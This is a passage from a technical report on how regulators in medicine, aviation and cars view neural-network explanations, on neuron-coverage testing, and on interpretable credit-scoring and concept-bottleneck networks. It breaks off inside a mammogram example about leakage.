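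Developers of AI-enabled devices must show the FDA that their devices are safe and effective. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that they describe the model, its inputs and its training data, report performance across relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the device in use. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles on transparency in 2024. These call for clear communication of a device's intended use, development and performance, and of its logic "when available", which allows for devices whose logic nobody can state.

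EU law has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745), software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs a certificate from an independent body, however clearly its maker explains it. The maker must manage the software's risks, verify and validate it, support its claims with a clinical evaluation, and describe its performance and limitations in the instructions. The maker could include neuron-level tests in the technical file, but the regulation doesn't require them.

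### Two kinds of explanation in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking about neurons. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA explains that engineers who develop a system, certification authorities and accident investigators want a very detailed view of its inner workings, while pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers want information they can use in the task at hand. EASA notes that details useful to a developer may mean nothing to these operational users.

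The applicant must identify what developers and certifiers each need explained and document the methods for explaining it. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the case that the system has no unintended behaviours. EASA's examples of methods for image networks include visualising filters and finding "maximally activating inputs", the inputs that produce a unit's highest activations. Analysts commonly use these inputs to label neurons. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and expects it to change as research progresses.

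Explanations for operators have different requirements. They must be clear, relevant to the task, suitably detailed and well timed. For example, the crew should be told before a system lowers the undercarriage, because this changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, a real-time explanation may be useless, and EASA allows it to come afterwards. The need for explanation also depends on how much authority the system has. An assistant that recommends a diversion needs a new form of explanation, but a display that only highlights other traffic does not. Operator explanations don't apply to fully autonomous systems, which have no operator.

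EASA also expects the applicant to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation". This is the closest EASA comes to requiring faithfulness. The concept paper suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but none for validity.

Good explanations don't replace evidence of performance. EASA says explainability is impractical without prior confidence that a system performs and behaves as intended. Aviation grades software and hardware by the harm a failure could cause, with level A the most serious. EASA will initially accept systems trained on labelled examples only if nothing in their machine-learning components is graded A or B, because it has little operating experience with them and lacks accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. Labelling a network's neurons would not exempt an applicant from this limit.

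The concept paper is guidance, and the binding rules are still being prepared. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal would follow in 2026. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the second proposal will link the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA told Halldale that it would classify systems by level of authority, with safety impact as a further criterion.

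EASA is also extending the concept paper to cover more autonomous systems and further AI techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) calls the new version, open for comment until 12 August 2026, the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. In September, EASA (2026) presented this version and the 2025 notice to Asia-Pacific regulators as proposals. It suggested that regulators ask an applicant what the system is for, whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and rare conditions, and how the system's explanations are handled. It did not suggest asking about individual neurons.

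### Road vehicles

For cars, the closest counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. The specification is voluntary, and ISO is not a regulator. It builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed processor. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun.

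Under ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer must derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, specify what the training and test data should contain, analyse how the component could go wrong, test it, and monitor it after release. The evidence from this work goes into an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Explanation methods can supply some of the evidence, but the manufacturer chooses which to use.

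### Why safety engineers looked to neurons

A manufacturer can follow all of these rules and still not know when it has tested a network enough. For conventional airborne software, the DO-178C standard provides a way to judge this. Engineers trace code back to written requirements, derive their tests from the same requirements, and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, the engineers may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may be unnecessary.

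The more dangerous a software failure would be, the stricter the required test coverage. For example, a rule might sound a warning if an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. One test with both conditions true runs every line, which satisfies statement coverage. The most critical software must meet a stricter standard called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires engineers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. They would need two more tests here, one with the aircraft high and the gear up and one with the aircraft low and the gear down, and neither should sound the warning.

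The FAA's roadmap acknowledges that engineers can't trace a trained network's weights to requirements in this way. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes this to the shift from development driven by requirements to development driven by data. Aerospace engineers reached a similar conclusion in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review of why existing standards can't be relied on for AI. A replacement standard for machine learning has been slow to arrive. In August 2025, its drafters at SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026.

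Code coverage is also useless for a network, because almost any input runs all the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input often achieved 100 percent code coverage while activating fewer than 10 percent of the neurons. They proposed counting neurons instead. A test set's neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in the set:

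neuron coverage = neurons activated at least once ÷ all neurons

Here is an invented driving network with five neurons and three test images.

| Test image | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Wet road | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Road at dusk | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the image of the dry road activates N1 and N3, so coverage is 40 percent. The wet road adds N2, which raises coverage to 60 percent. The road at dusk activates only neurons already covered, so coverage stays at 60 percent, although driving at dusk may well be the most dangerous of the three situations. If the engineer lowers the threshold to 0.25, N5 also counts and coverage rises to 80 percent without any new tests.

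N4 never activates, and the coverage figure doesn't show what would activate it. If someone had established that N4 responds to cyclists, testers would know to test the network with cyclists. Accurate labels could therefore restore some of the meaning that a coverage gap has in conventional software.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The first results were encouraging. Pei and colleagues built a tool that alters an input to activate neurons that earlier tests had missed and, at the same time, make several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network steered correctly in a road scene but turned towards the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. The tool's tests achieved 34.4 percent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random tests. Retraining networks on the tool's tests improved accuracy by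 up to 3 percent.

The tool was also searching directly for disagreements between networks, so these results don't show that coverage found the errors. Pei and colleagues wrote that high coverage alone might not expose many errors. *DeepTest* (2017) found that coverage in driving networks changed with the steering angle and differed between left and right turns. It concluded that coverage is a good proxy for how varied the tests are, but varied tests can still miss important faults.

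A deeper problem is that tests can cover every neuron without testing neurons together. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. A picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would cover both neurons but miss this error, because neither picture activates both neurons at once.

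*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC to address this. Its sign-sign coverage applies to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. To cover a pair, testers need two inputs that differ in whether the earlier neuron is on or off and whether the later one is, while every other neuron in the earlier layer stays on or stays off. The paper proves that this criterion is stricter than neuron coverage.

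Being stricter did not make sign-sign coverage better at finding faults. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried it on an image classifier, using 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, with different proportions of adversarial inputs (images altered to make a network fail). Sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54). This was a small experiment with one network and one method of attack, but it agreed with the paper's main study, which found no moderate or strong positive correlation for five other coverage measures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* had reached the conclusion stated in its title in 2019.

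One reply from supporters of coverage is that the critics looked for the wrong faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-driven testing is less effective than gradient-based testing, which uses the network's own mathematics to calculate what change to an input will make it give a wrong answer. But retraining networks with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had found. Coverage may therefore lead testers to faults that the stronger method leaves in place, which is a reason to use both.

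The other reply is that counting single neurons was too crude. *NPC* (2022) instead measures coverage of the paths through a network that lead to its decisions. With test sets of 500 inputs, path coverage correlated strongly with how evenly the network's answers were spread across categories. With sets of 100, some correlations were negative. This is again evidence about the variety of answers, and a test set can produce evenly spread answers without exposing any errors.

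A more recent measure, Neural Coverage, uses no threshold and measures how widely activations vary and how neurons vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower the score, which is awkward for an auditor. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

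The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, running the ±5 tests first gives a final score of 62.5 and running them last gives 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42 percent. Two auditors with the same network and the same tests could therefore report different coverage. The measure also has no maximum, so an engineer can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues still think it could help guide tools that generate tests. That is a reasonable use for neuron coverage in general, but a high score is poor evidence that testing is complete.

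### What regulators could accept neuron-level evidence for

Labels are more promising than coverage scores, but they are better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. Suppose a developer finds a unit in a melanoma classifier that responds to rulers, which doctors often place beside suspicious moles, and shows that switching it off changes diagnoses. The FDA or an EU certification body could accept this as evidence of a specific risk, and could accept a repeat of the test after retraining as evidence that the developer had reduced the risk. Neither would have reason to accept these tests in place of clinical results, because the classifier could still miss melanomas for other reasons.

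EASA could accept the same kind of finding as part of the developer's search for bias and unintended behaviour. A search that found nothing would be weak evidence that the system had no unintended behaviour, because such behaviour could come from a unit that nobody had labelled. The developer would have to turn the finding into a short warning for pilots about when not to trust the system. A car manufacturer could cite a finding like this in an assurance argument, alongside road tests of the same claim, to support one claim, such as that the network does not identify pedestrians by the crossing they stand on.

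For US software seeking the exemption, labels could help only with the part of Criterion 4 about how the logic applied to a particular patient, and only if the doctor could check the labels against the record.

Even for these limited purposes, a regulator would have to decide whether to trust the labels. Lan and colleagues argue that developers of medical and autonomous systems make little use of findings about networks' internals because nobody can certify that the findings are valid. They propose basic checks, such as running the same labelling method on a network with random weights. If the labels for the random network are equally convincing, the regulator has little reason to trust those for the trained network.

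## Credit-scoring networks built so that each hidden unit gives a reason

Some credit-scoring companies restrict a neural network during training so that anyone can describe a hidden unit from its inputs. This is meant to spare analysts from having to guess what each neuron does after training and then defend the guess. FICO, the US company behind the widely used FICO Score, has the most developed version. It wants to take the reasons in an adverse action notice directly from the hidden units, so that lenders could replace their scorecards with more accurate networks and still explain every refusal. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from FICO's own patents, slides and blog posts, so it mostly shows what the company claims.

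### Splitting units until each has two inputs

In an ordinary network every input feeds every hidden unit. Zoldi and Rahman (2021), in *System and Method for Generating Explainable Latent Features of Machine Learning Models*, a FICO patent, describe how to thin out these connections. They train an ordinary network and then add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

C = C₀ + (λ/p) Σ|w|

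C₀ measures the network's errors, p is the number of training records, Σ|w| is the total size of the weights, and λ sets how heavily that total counts. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount at each step. This removes the small weights and keeps those that matter for accuracy, so most units lose most of their inputs.

Zoldi and Rahman usually count a unit as readable if it has no more than two remaining inputs, because people have trouble visualising more than two dimensions. If a unit has more, they train a small network to predict its activation from the same inputs. This network replaces the unit, and they repeat the process on any of its units that still have too many inputs.

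*Deep But Explainable* (Zoldi and Rahman, 2019) works through a mortgage example in which one hidden unit has four inputs: the share of credit accounts that have never been delinquent, the number that have ever been 60 or more days late, the number of revolving accounts with a balance of at least $500, and the total number of accounts. Two rounds of splitting turn this unit into three readable ones. The first combines the share never delinquent with the number ever 60 days late, the second combines the share never delinquent with the number of revolving accounts with balances of at least $500, and the third uses only the total number of accounts.

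The guarantee covers only units connected directly to the inputs. Splitting also leaves units between the readable ones and the output, and these combine the readable units' results. Each replacement network only approximates what it replaces, so its errors carry through to the score.

According to the patent, a network can be simplified "without perceptible loss in predictive power", but the simpler network can miss subtle distinctions between groups of borrowers. The patent proposes training a separate simplified network for each group. An auditor would then have to know which network scored which applicant, since the units can differ between networks.

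FICO reports in its *Deep Dive* that it has deployed the method in its analytics software. A lender can use the simplified network directly or copy the combinations it learns into an ordinary scorecard. FICO does not name any lender that does either.

### Nine reasons for each unit

Even a unit with two inputs can take any value in a continuous range, and nobody can write a separate reason for each value. Nalborski (2025) reduces the range to a few states in a set of FICO slides titled *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*. The units use tanh, which is like the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. Tanh is nearly flat at both ends, so once a unit is close to its limit, a stronger input hardly changes its activation.

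Each input to a hidden unit contributes its value multiplied by its weight. Nalborski assigns that contribution the state −1, 0 or +1, depending on whether it falls in the low, middle or high region of tanh. Two inputs give 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, three give 27 and six give 729. An analyst has to write a reason for every combination, which Nalborski considers impossible for a unit with six inputs. A network of 15 hidden units would need 135 reasons with two inputs per unit and 10,935 with six.

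Nalborski's example is a unit that reads the number of debts of $500 or more sent to collections and the age of the applicant's credit history:

| | High credit age (−1) | Typical credit age (0) | Low credit age (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few collections (−1)** | Few collections and high credit age | Few collections | Few collections offset by low credit age, or the reverse |
| **Typical collections (0)** | High credit age | Typical collections and typical credit age | Low credit age |
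| **Many collections (+1)** | Many collections offset by high credit age, or the reverse | Many collections | Many collections and low credit age |

In the two mixed cells, the wording depends on which contribution is larger.

These labels are much better than one like "unstable finances" because they refer only to facts in the applicant's credit file, which the applicant can check, and because the weights show which facts count and in which direction.

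The middle state could cause trouble, though. In earlier slides, FICO treated a unit as saturated once its activation passed 0.95. If the states use the same boundary and each input contributes 1.5, both inputs count as typical, since tanh(1.5) is 0.91. Together they contribute 3.0, which gives an activation of 0.995, almost the maximum. The reason listed for this saturated unit would then be "typical collections and typical credit age", which is useless as a reason for refusal. Nalborski does not give the actual boundaries, so an auditor should ask for them and count how often an important unit falls in the middle cell.

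The earlier slides by Nalborski (2023), *First-to-Saturate Principle for Consistent Explanations of Neural Networks*, instead explained each hidden unit by the smallest set of inputs that saturated it. The example network had 144 inputs and 15 hidden units, and each unit kept six to eight inputs. In one illustration, three inputs produced an activation of 0.956 and all six produced 0.964, so omitting the other three changed the activation little.

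In another illustration, the method omits an input that contributes −0.8. If the reported inputs only just bring the activation to 0.95, restoring this one would lower it to about 0.77. Nalborski omits the input from the activation as well as the explanation, so the two can still match. An auditor should check that the lender's live system also omits it from both.

### From units to a list of reasons

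*Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (2019), an Equifax paper, quotes the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which limits the key factors disclosed with a credit score to four, listed in order of their effect on the score. Nalborski therefore picks a number N, usually three or four, and trains the network so that its output depends mainly on N hidden units at a time.

The method multiplies each unit's activation by its output weight to get the unit's term. It ranks the terms by size, ignoring sign, and reinforces the N largest when it adjusts the weights. The largest terms can come from different units for different applicants. In *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, an abstract for the same work, Zoldi and Nalborski add that this reinforcement stops large groups of units from becoming useful only in combination.

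Once the network is in use, the lender gets the reasons for one applicant as follows:

1. Calculate every unit's term and add the terms to get the score.
2. Keep the N largest terms, again ignoring their signs.
3. For each unit kept, find the states of its two inputs and look up the reason.

Nalborski illustrates this with six units and N = 3.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | Sum |
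|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −3.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Three largest | 1.2 | 2.3 | | | −3.2 | | +0.3 |

The three units that supply the reasons add up to +0.3, but the whole score is −0.3. In the slides, a high score means a high risk of default. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above zero and the output has no bias term, the network approves the applicant even though the reported units point to refusal.

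An approved applicant doesn't need a notice, so the harm arises when the lender refuses. Reversing every sign makes the total +0.3, which is a refusal. The three largest terms in absolute value are then +3.2, −2.3 and −1.2, but the two negative terms helped the applicant. A notice built from all three would give two false reasons and omit a real one, unit 4, whose +0.9 counted against the applicant.

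The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines key factors as those "adversely affecting the credit score", which excludes the two that helped the score. Omitting unit 4 could also violate Regulation B's commentary, which says that no principal reason may be left out. A lender could solve much of this by discarding the terms that helped and ranking the rest, but Nalborski's slides don't include that step.

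Three reasons, each from a unit with two inputs, can include six different facts. If each fact counts as a key factor, the reasons could also exceed the limit of four.

FICO says that training makes the omitted terms small. Zoldi and Nalborski write that only three or four units "can cooperate" in producing a response. If so, the reported reasons would nearly always agree with the score. But neither the abstract nor the slides give the size of the other terms after training, the accuracy of the restricted network, or how often its reasons disagree with its decisions. The slide that shows a trained network in use has the same six numbers, and −0.9 is not small compared with 1.2, but these numbers are only an illustration and don't show how a real network would behave.

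An auditor with access to the network could measure how much of the score the reported terms leave out for the lender's own applicants. This share is the total size of the omitted terms divided by the total size of all terms, which in the example is 1.2 ÷ 7.9, or 15 percent. The auditor should also add the bias to the reported terms and count how often this sum and the full score fall on opposite sides of the lender's cut-off. Leaving out 15 percent reversed the decision in the example, so a low average share would not be very reassuring, and the figures for applicants close to the cut-off matter most.

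Even a large term that counts against the applicant may explain little. If a unit adds about 3 to almost everyone's score, a term of 3.2 will rank first without showing why this applicant failed and others passed. Comparing each term with its average among applicants near the pass mark would fix this and be closer to the methods in the official commentary.

### Networks in which a better input can't hurt

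Limiting a unit to two inputs doesn't stop it from learning a perverse relationship, such as a longer credit history making a borrower riskier. In *Trusted AI*, FICO therefore adds a monotonic constraint, so raising a given input can only move the score in one direction. In the second part of the series, also called *Trusted AI*, FICO explains that it does this by controlling the signs of the weights. For example, if an input has a weight of −2.2 into a hidden unit and that unit has a weight of −1.7 into the output, raising the input lowers the unit's value and so raises the output.

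Equifax, one of the three main US credit bureaus, relies on this constraint alone. In the patent *Machine-learning techniques for monotonic neural networks*, Turner, Jordan and Joshua (2020) multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output and require that the product never be negative, or never be positive if the input should lower the output. Training penalises violations. If the trained network still breaks the rule, the system increases the penalty and trains again. If the network fits the data too poorly, the system reduces the penalty.

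The invented lender's network from the first section already satisfies such a rule. The products along its two paths are 4 × −5 = −20 and 2 × −5 = −10, so using more credit or missing more payments can only reduce the chance of approval.

Once the direction is fixed, the best value of each input is always at one end of its range. Equifax can then rank the inputs by how many points the applicant loses by not having the best value, a method called "points below maximum". Credit use is the first reason for applicant A because reducing it to zero would raise the output from 0.10 to 0.80, while clearing all missed payments would raise it only to 0.23.

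The reasons come from the inputs and the score, so nobody has to label the hidden units. The constraint on the weights prevents a reason from getting the direction of an input's effect wrong. A lender that needs only a list of reasons can therefore use a neural network without assigning roles to its neurons.

The points lost for one input can still depend on the others, as with missed payments in the invented network. In a network with several hidden units, this could change the order of the reasons, so the lender should record the values it used for the other inputs.

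Equifax claims in *How Neural Network Models Put Financial Services Within Reach* that the reasons from its constrained networks are "always logical and actionable". The main public evidence is *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021). Its authors all work for Equifax, and the models were research versions that the company never put into production.

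McBurnett and colleagues tested whether a simpler model could explain a network's credit scores. They built a constrained network with 30 inputs and a logistic regression, a traditional scoring model, with the same inputs. The two models' reasons differed in content or order for 95 percent of consumers. For one consumer, the network ranked the number of debts in collections as the biggest problem, but the logistic regression ranked credit card use first, which was not among the network's top four reasons. The consumer could have paid down the cards without fixing the main problem. This is good evidence against taking reasons from a different model, because the simpler model's reasons were compared with those of the network that produced the score.

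Another experiment compared a constrained and an unconstrained network trained to predict default on subprime car loans, and 99.79 percent of their reasons differed. This doesn't show that the unconstrained network's reasons are unfaithful, because the two networks are different models that give different scores. Changes in the order of the reasons also counted as differences.

The individual cases are more persuasive. In one, the unconstrained network gave a consumer a higher score for having more money past due. A reason that accurately described how that network reached its score could still lead the consumer to do the wrong thing.

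The constraint guarantees only that improving one input, with everything else unchanged, can't make the score worse. That doesn't support McBurnett and colleagues' conclusion that a consumer who responds to the reasons will always see the score improve. The score might not change, and in practice one action often changes several inputs. Closing a credit card, for instance, might affect both the number of accounts and their average age. Some of the reasons in the paper are also hard to act on, such as "age of bankcard accounts", which a consumer can improve mainly by waiting.

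### Hidden units that are small risk models

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, give each hidden unit a meaning that an auditor can test against outcomes. They used a FICO dataset of about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, with 23 inputs, and sorted the inputs into ten groups called subscales. One subscale, for example, contains three measures of how long the applicant has had credit. Each subscale is a hidden unit that estimates the probability of default from its own inputs alone, and the output combines the ten estimates:

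rₖ = σ(bₖ + Σ fₚ(xₚ))

r = σ(b + Σ αₖrₖ)

Here rₖ is the estimate from subscale k, fₚ(xₚ) is the number of points for the applicant's value of input p, αₖ is the weight of the subscale in the final estimate r, and bₖ and b are biases.

The points come from thresholds. One input, an external risk estimate, has thresholds at 64, 71, 76 and 81, and lower values mean greater risk. An applicant with a value of 33 is below all four, so they get 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768 points. A fixed adjustment of −1.094 brings the total to 1.799. Training can't make the points for any of these thresholds negative, so a worse value can never lower the estimated risk.

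Because a subscale's activation is a probability, an auditor can check it against outcomes. Among applicants to whom the subscale gives an 80 percent chance of default, about 80 percent should default. This check doesn't work for a two-input FICO unit, whose activation isn't meant to match any observed rate. Chen and colleagues allow a lender to fine-tune all the layers together after training, which could make each subscale less accurate as an estimate on its own, so the auditor should check the final version.

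The model also avoids the reversal in FICO's example. The weights αₖ and the probabilities can't be negative, so every subscale adds to the risk, and the reasons can't include one that reduced it. The reasons may still leave out something that counted against the applicant.

Chen and colleagues find the reasons by taking the two subscales that add the most points to the final score, and then the two biggest factors within each. One example applicant has an estimated 95.2 percent risk of default. The top two subscales are delinquency, which adds 1.973 points, and length of credit history, which adds 1.947. The four reasons are a recent delinquency, a share of never-delinquent accounts of 95 percent or less, an average account age of 48 months or less, and an average account age of 69 months or less. The last reason is redundant, since any average of 48 months or less is also 69 or less. A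 lender would have to merge the two before sending a notice.

The external risk estimate is a harder problem because it summarizes other risk markers. Its subscale is easy to read, but an applicant whose notice listed "external risk estimate" as a reason would learn only that another score was bad.

FICO's experts gave this work an award in the company's Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. The award is evidence that specialists found the work useful, but not that rejected applicants would understand the reasons.

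### How much accuracy the restrictions cost

The gains FICO claims over scorecards vary widely. In *Deep But Explainable*, Zoldi and Rahman report an improvement of about 15 percent on home-equity loans, measured by the KS statistic, which is the largest gap between the score distributions of good and bad borrowers. The slides show this figure beside the ordinary network, before the company simplifies it. For the FICO Score itself, the gain was less than 2 percent, but building the model took 40 hours of work instead of the 800 needed with the usual method. When a score is already well built, networks may be more useful for saving time than for predicting default better.

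Most of the other studies measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues report the following averages from ten rounds of testing:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| The same model without subscales | 73.6% | 0.805 |
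| Ordinary two-layer network, same thresholds | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), same thresholds | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Ordinary two-layer network, original inputs | 68.4% | 0.750 |

The restrictions did not visibly reduce accuracy, but the hidden layer added almost nothing to it. Most of the improvement over the ordinary network with original inputs came from dividing the inputs at well-chosen thresholds. The subscales make the model easier to read, but the results on this dataset give no reason to expect them to make it more accurate.

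Other studies also found only small differences in performance between models with and without monotonic constraints. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) trained two networks on a dataset of 50,000 records. The unconstrained network did slightly better on the training data (0.810 against 0.807) but worse on the test data (0.787 against 0.797), probably because the constraint kept the other network from learning accidental patterns. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) tested decision-tree ensembles on five public credit datasets. The constraint typically reduced AUC by less than 0.2 percent on the two large datasets, and the average reduction across all five was 0.6 to 0.9 percent, depending on the software. At a European lender, McBurnett and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.711 for a constrained network with 30 inputs and 0.712 for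 an unconstrained tree ensemble with 80 inputs, converted from the Gini scores they report.

These results cover monotonic constraints and subscales, but not FICO's 2025 method, which also pushes the score to depend on only three or four units. That restriction could reduce accuracy more, because a borrower's risk may come from many small problems.

Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, raises a different objection: these studies compare constrained models with unconstrained ones, but lenders can already get the same guarantee without a network. A constrained tree ensemble that uses summaries such as average balance over six months can be monotonic from start to finish, so the fair test is whether a constrained network beats such an ensemble. Equifax has patented monotonic networks for data that change over time, but Tan notes that no public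 evaluation compares them with this alternative.

Tan also disagrees with Chen and colleagues about the law. Chen and colleagues describe monotonic constraints as essential to the legal requirements for lending. Tan treats the strictest form, in which every input must obey the rule, as a choice the modeller should defend, not a regulatory mandate. Tan's position fits the main US rules better, since they require accurate reasons and sound models but don't prescribe a particular shape for the score.

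### Readable units that stand in for race or sex

A unit can have an accurate label, only one or two inputs and a sensible direction, and still act as a proxy for a protected characteristic. In *Ethical AI*, Zoldi and Rahman (2019), both FICO staff, give the example of a predictor used in criminal justice, whether someone was raised by a single parent. They say that it doubles a person's chance of being flagged, whatever their race, but that Black people are three times as likely to be affected by it. The label "raised by a single parent" is accurate but doesn't show this disparity.

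Combining two inputs can have the same effect. In the same slides, 4 percent of Black people and 30 percent of white people are wealthy and live in safe neighbourhoods. A two-input unit that rewarded this combination would be easy to read but would heavily favour white applicants. Zoldi and Rahman conclude that removing race from the inputs isn't enough.

In a test described in *Fighting Bias*, FICO trained networks on public census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. In the data, 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women earned more than that. The ordinary network used race and gender when they were included as inputs, but the version with two-input units dropped both. FICO suggests that the penalty on weights removes weaker relationships and keeps the strongest.

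Dropping the gender column doesn't remove all information about gender. The public census file also records whether a person is a husband or a wife, and a network could infer gender from that. When FICO skewed the data more heavily towards some groups, differences by race and gender appeared in the units' activations, and the company acknowledges that its method isn't guaranteed to prevent them.

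To remove bias, FICO compares each unit's activations across groups. If the distributions differ, it bans that unit's pair of inputs from sharing a unit, retrains the network and checks again, until no unit shows a difference. The test is useful, and its results are much easier to act on when a unit has two inputs than when it has 144. FICO calls the final network unbiased, but that claim is too strong, because either input in a banned pair can still act as a proxy by itself. A difference between groups may reflect real differences in repayment, so an auditor should also compare the groups among people who went on to repay.

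Checking the units one at a time can also miss bias in the final score. Suppose a lender refuses applicants only when two units are both high, and each unit is high for half the people in each of two groups. In the first group, both units are high for the same people, so the lender refuses half the group. In the second group, each unit is high for a different half, so the lender refuses nobody. Each unit would pass FICO's test, because its activations have the same distribution in both groups.

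FICO also states that the FICO Score contains no variables that act as proxies for protected groups. That claim about its established score can't be extended to a new network whose units combine inputs in new ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that an unfaithful notice could give an innocuous reason when a protected characteristic was the real basis for a refusal. If the network relies on a proxy, even a faithful notice can hide the problem, because the network did use the innocuous reason. To find the problem, an auditor needs the applicants' race and sex, or good estimates of them, and has to compare refusal rates as well as labels.

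## Networks trained to pass through named findings

A lender's network starts from inputs that already have names, such as the age of a credit history, but an X-ray gives a network only pixels, and an accident report gives it only words. Limiting a hidden unit to two pixels would not make it easier to read, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Designers can instead build a concept bottleneck model. They list findings that a specialist would recognise, such as a bone spur, train units to estimate them, and make the network decide from those estimates alone.

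### From image to findings to decision

The model has two stages. The first, g, takes the input x and produces one number for each named finding. The second, f, takes those numbers and produces the decision:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here c stands for the true findings and y for the right answer, and the hats mark the network's predictions. If nothing else connects the image to the decision, the image can affect the decision only through the predicted findings. A doctor can read these findings, change one and see whether the decision changes.

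Developers need training examples in which someone has recorded every finding as well as the right answer. They can use these examples in three ways:

- **Independent training.** The first stage learns to predict the findings. The second learns separately, from the true findings.
- **Sequential training.** The first stage learns in the same way and is then frozen. The second learns from the first stage's predictions, mistakes included.
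- **Joint training.** Both stages learn together, and training minimises (error in the decision) + λ × (error in the findings).

The number λ sets how much the findings count in the total. If λ is small, training can lower the total by moving a finding's number away from the truth, provided the decision improves enough.

### Ten findings in a knee X-ray

The idea is older than modern neural networks, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave it its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They used 36,369 knee X-rays to predict the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The bottleneck had ten findings, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists use these findings to set the grade, so the list suited the task unusually well.

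| Model | Typical error in the grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 0.418 |
| Joint | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no findings | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it did on a harder one, where the model had to use 112 attributes such as wing colour to distinguish 200 bird species. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5 percent of the birds, the joint model 19.9 percent and the independent model 24.0 percent.

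Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist correcting the findings, using a program that replaced predicted findings with the values recorded in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model did best, which makes sense because its second stage had learned from true findings.

One joint model, trained with λ = 0.01, performed slightly worse when given the true findings. Its second stage had evidently learned to use information in the first stage's outputs other than the findings they were named after.

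### How a score of 0.62 can reveal the hospital

These networks usually predict a finding as a score, such as 0.62, rather than a yes or no. The exact score can carry information about things other than the named finding, an effect researchers call leakage.

Suppose a network reads mammograms from 400 patients and has one named finding, "irregular margin", meaning that a mass has a ragged edge. Half the patients come from a cancer centre, where cancer is common, and half from a local clinic, where it is rarer.

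| Patients | True margin | Predicted score | Patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at the cancer centre | Irregular | 0.93 | 90 |
| 100 at the local clinic | Irregular | 0.62 | 30 |
| 100 at the cancer centre | Smooth | 0.30 | 30 |
| 100 at the local clinic | Smooth | 0.10 | 10 |

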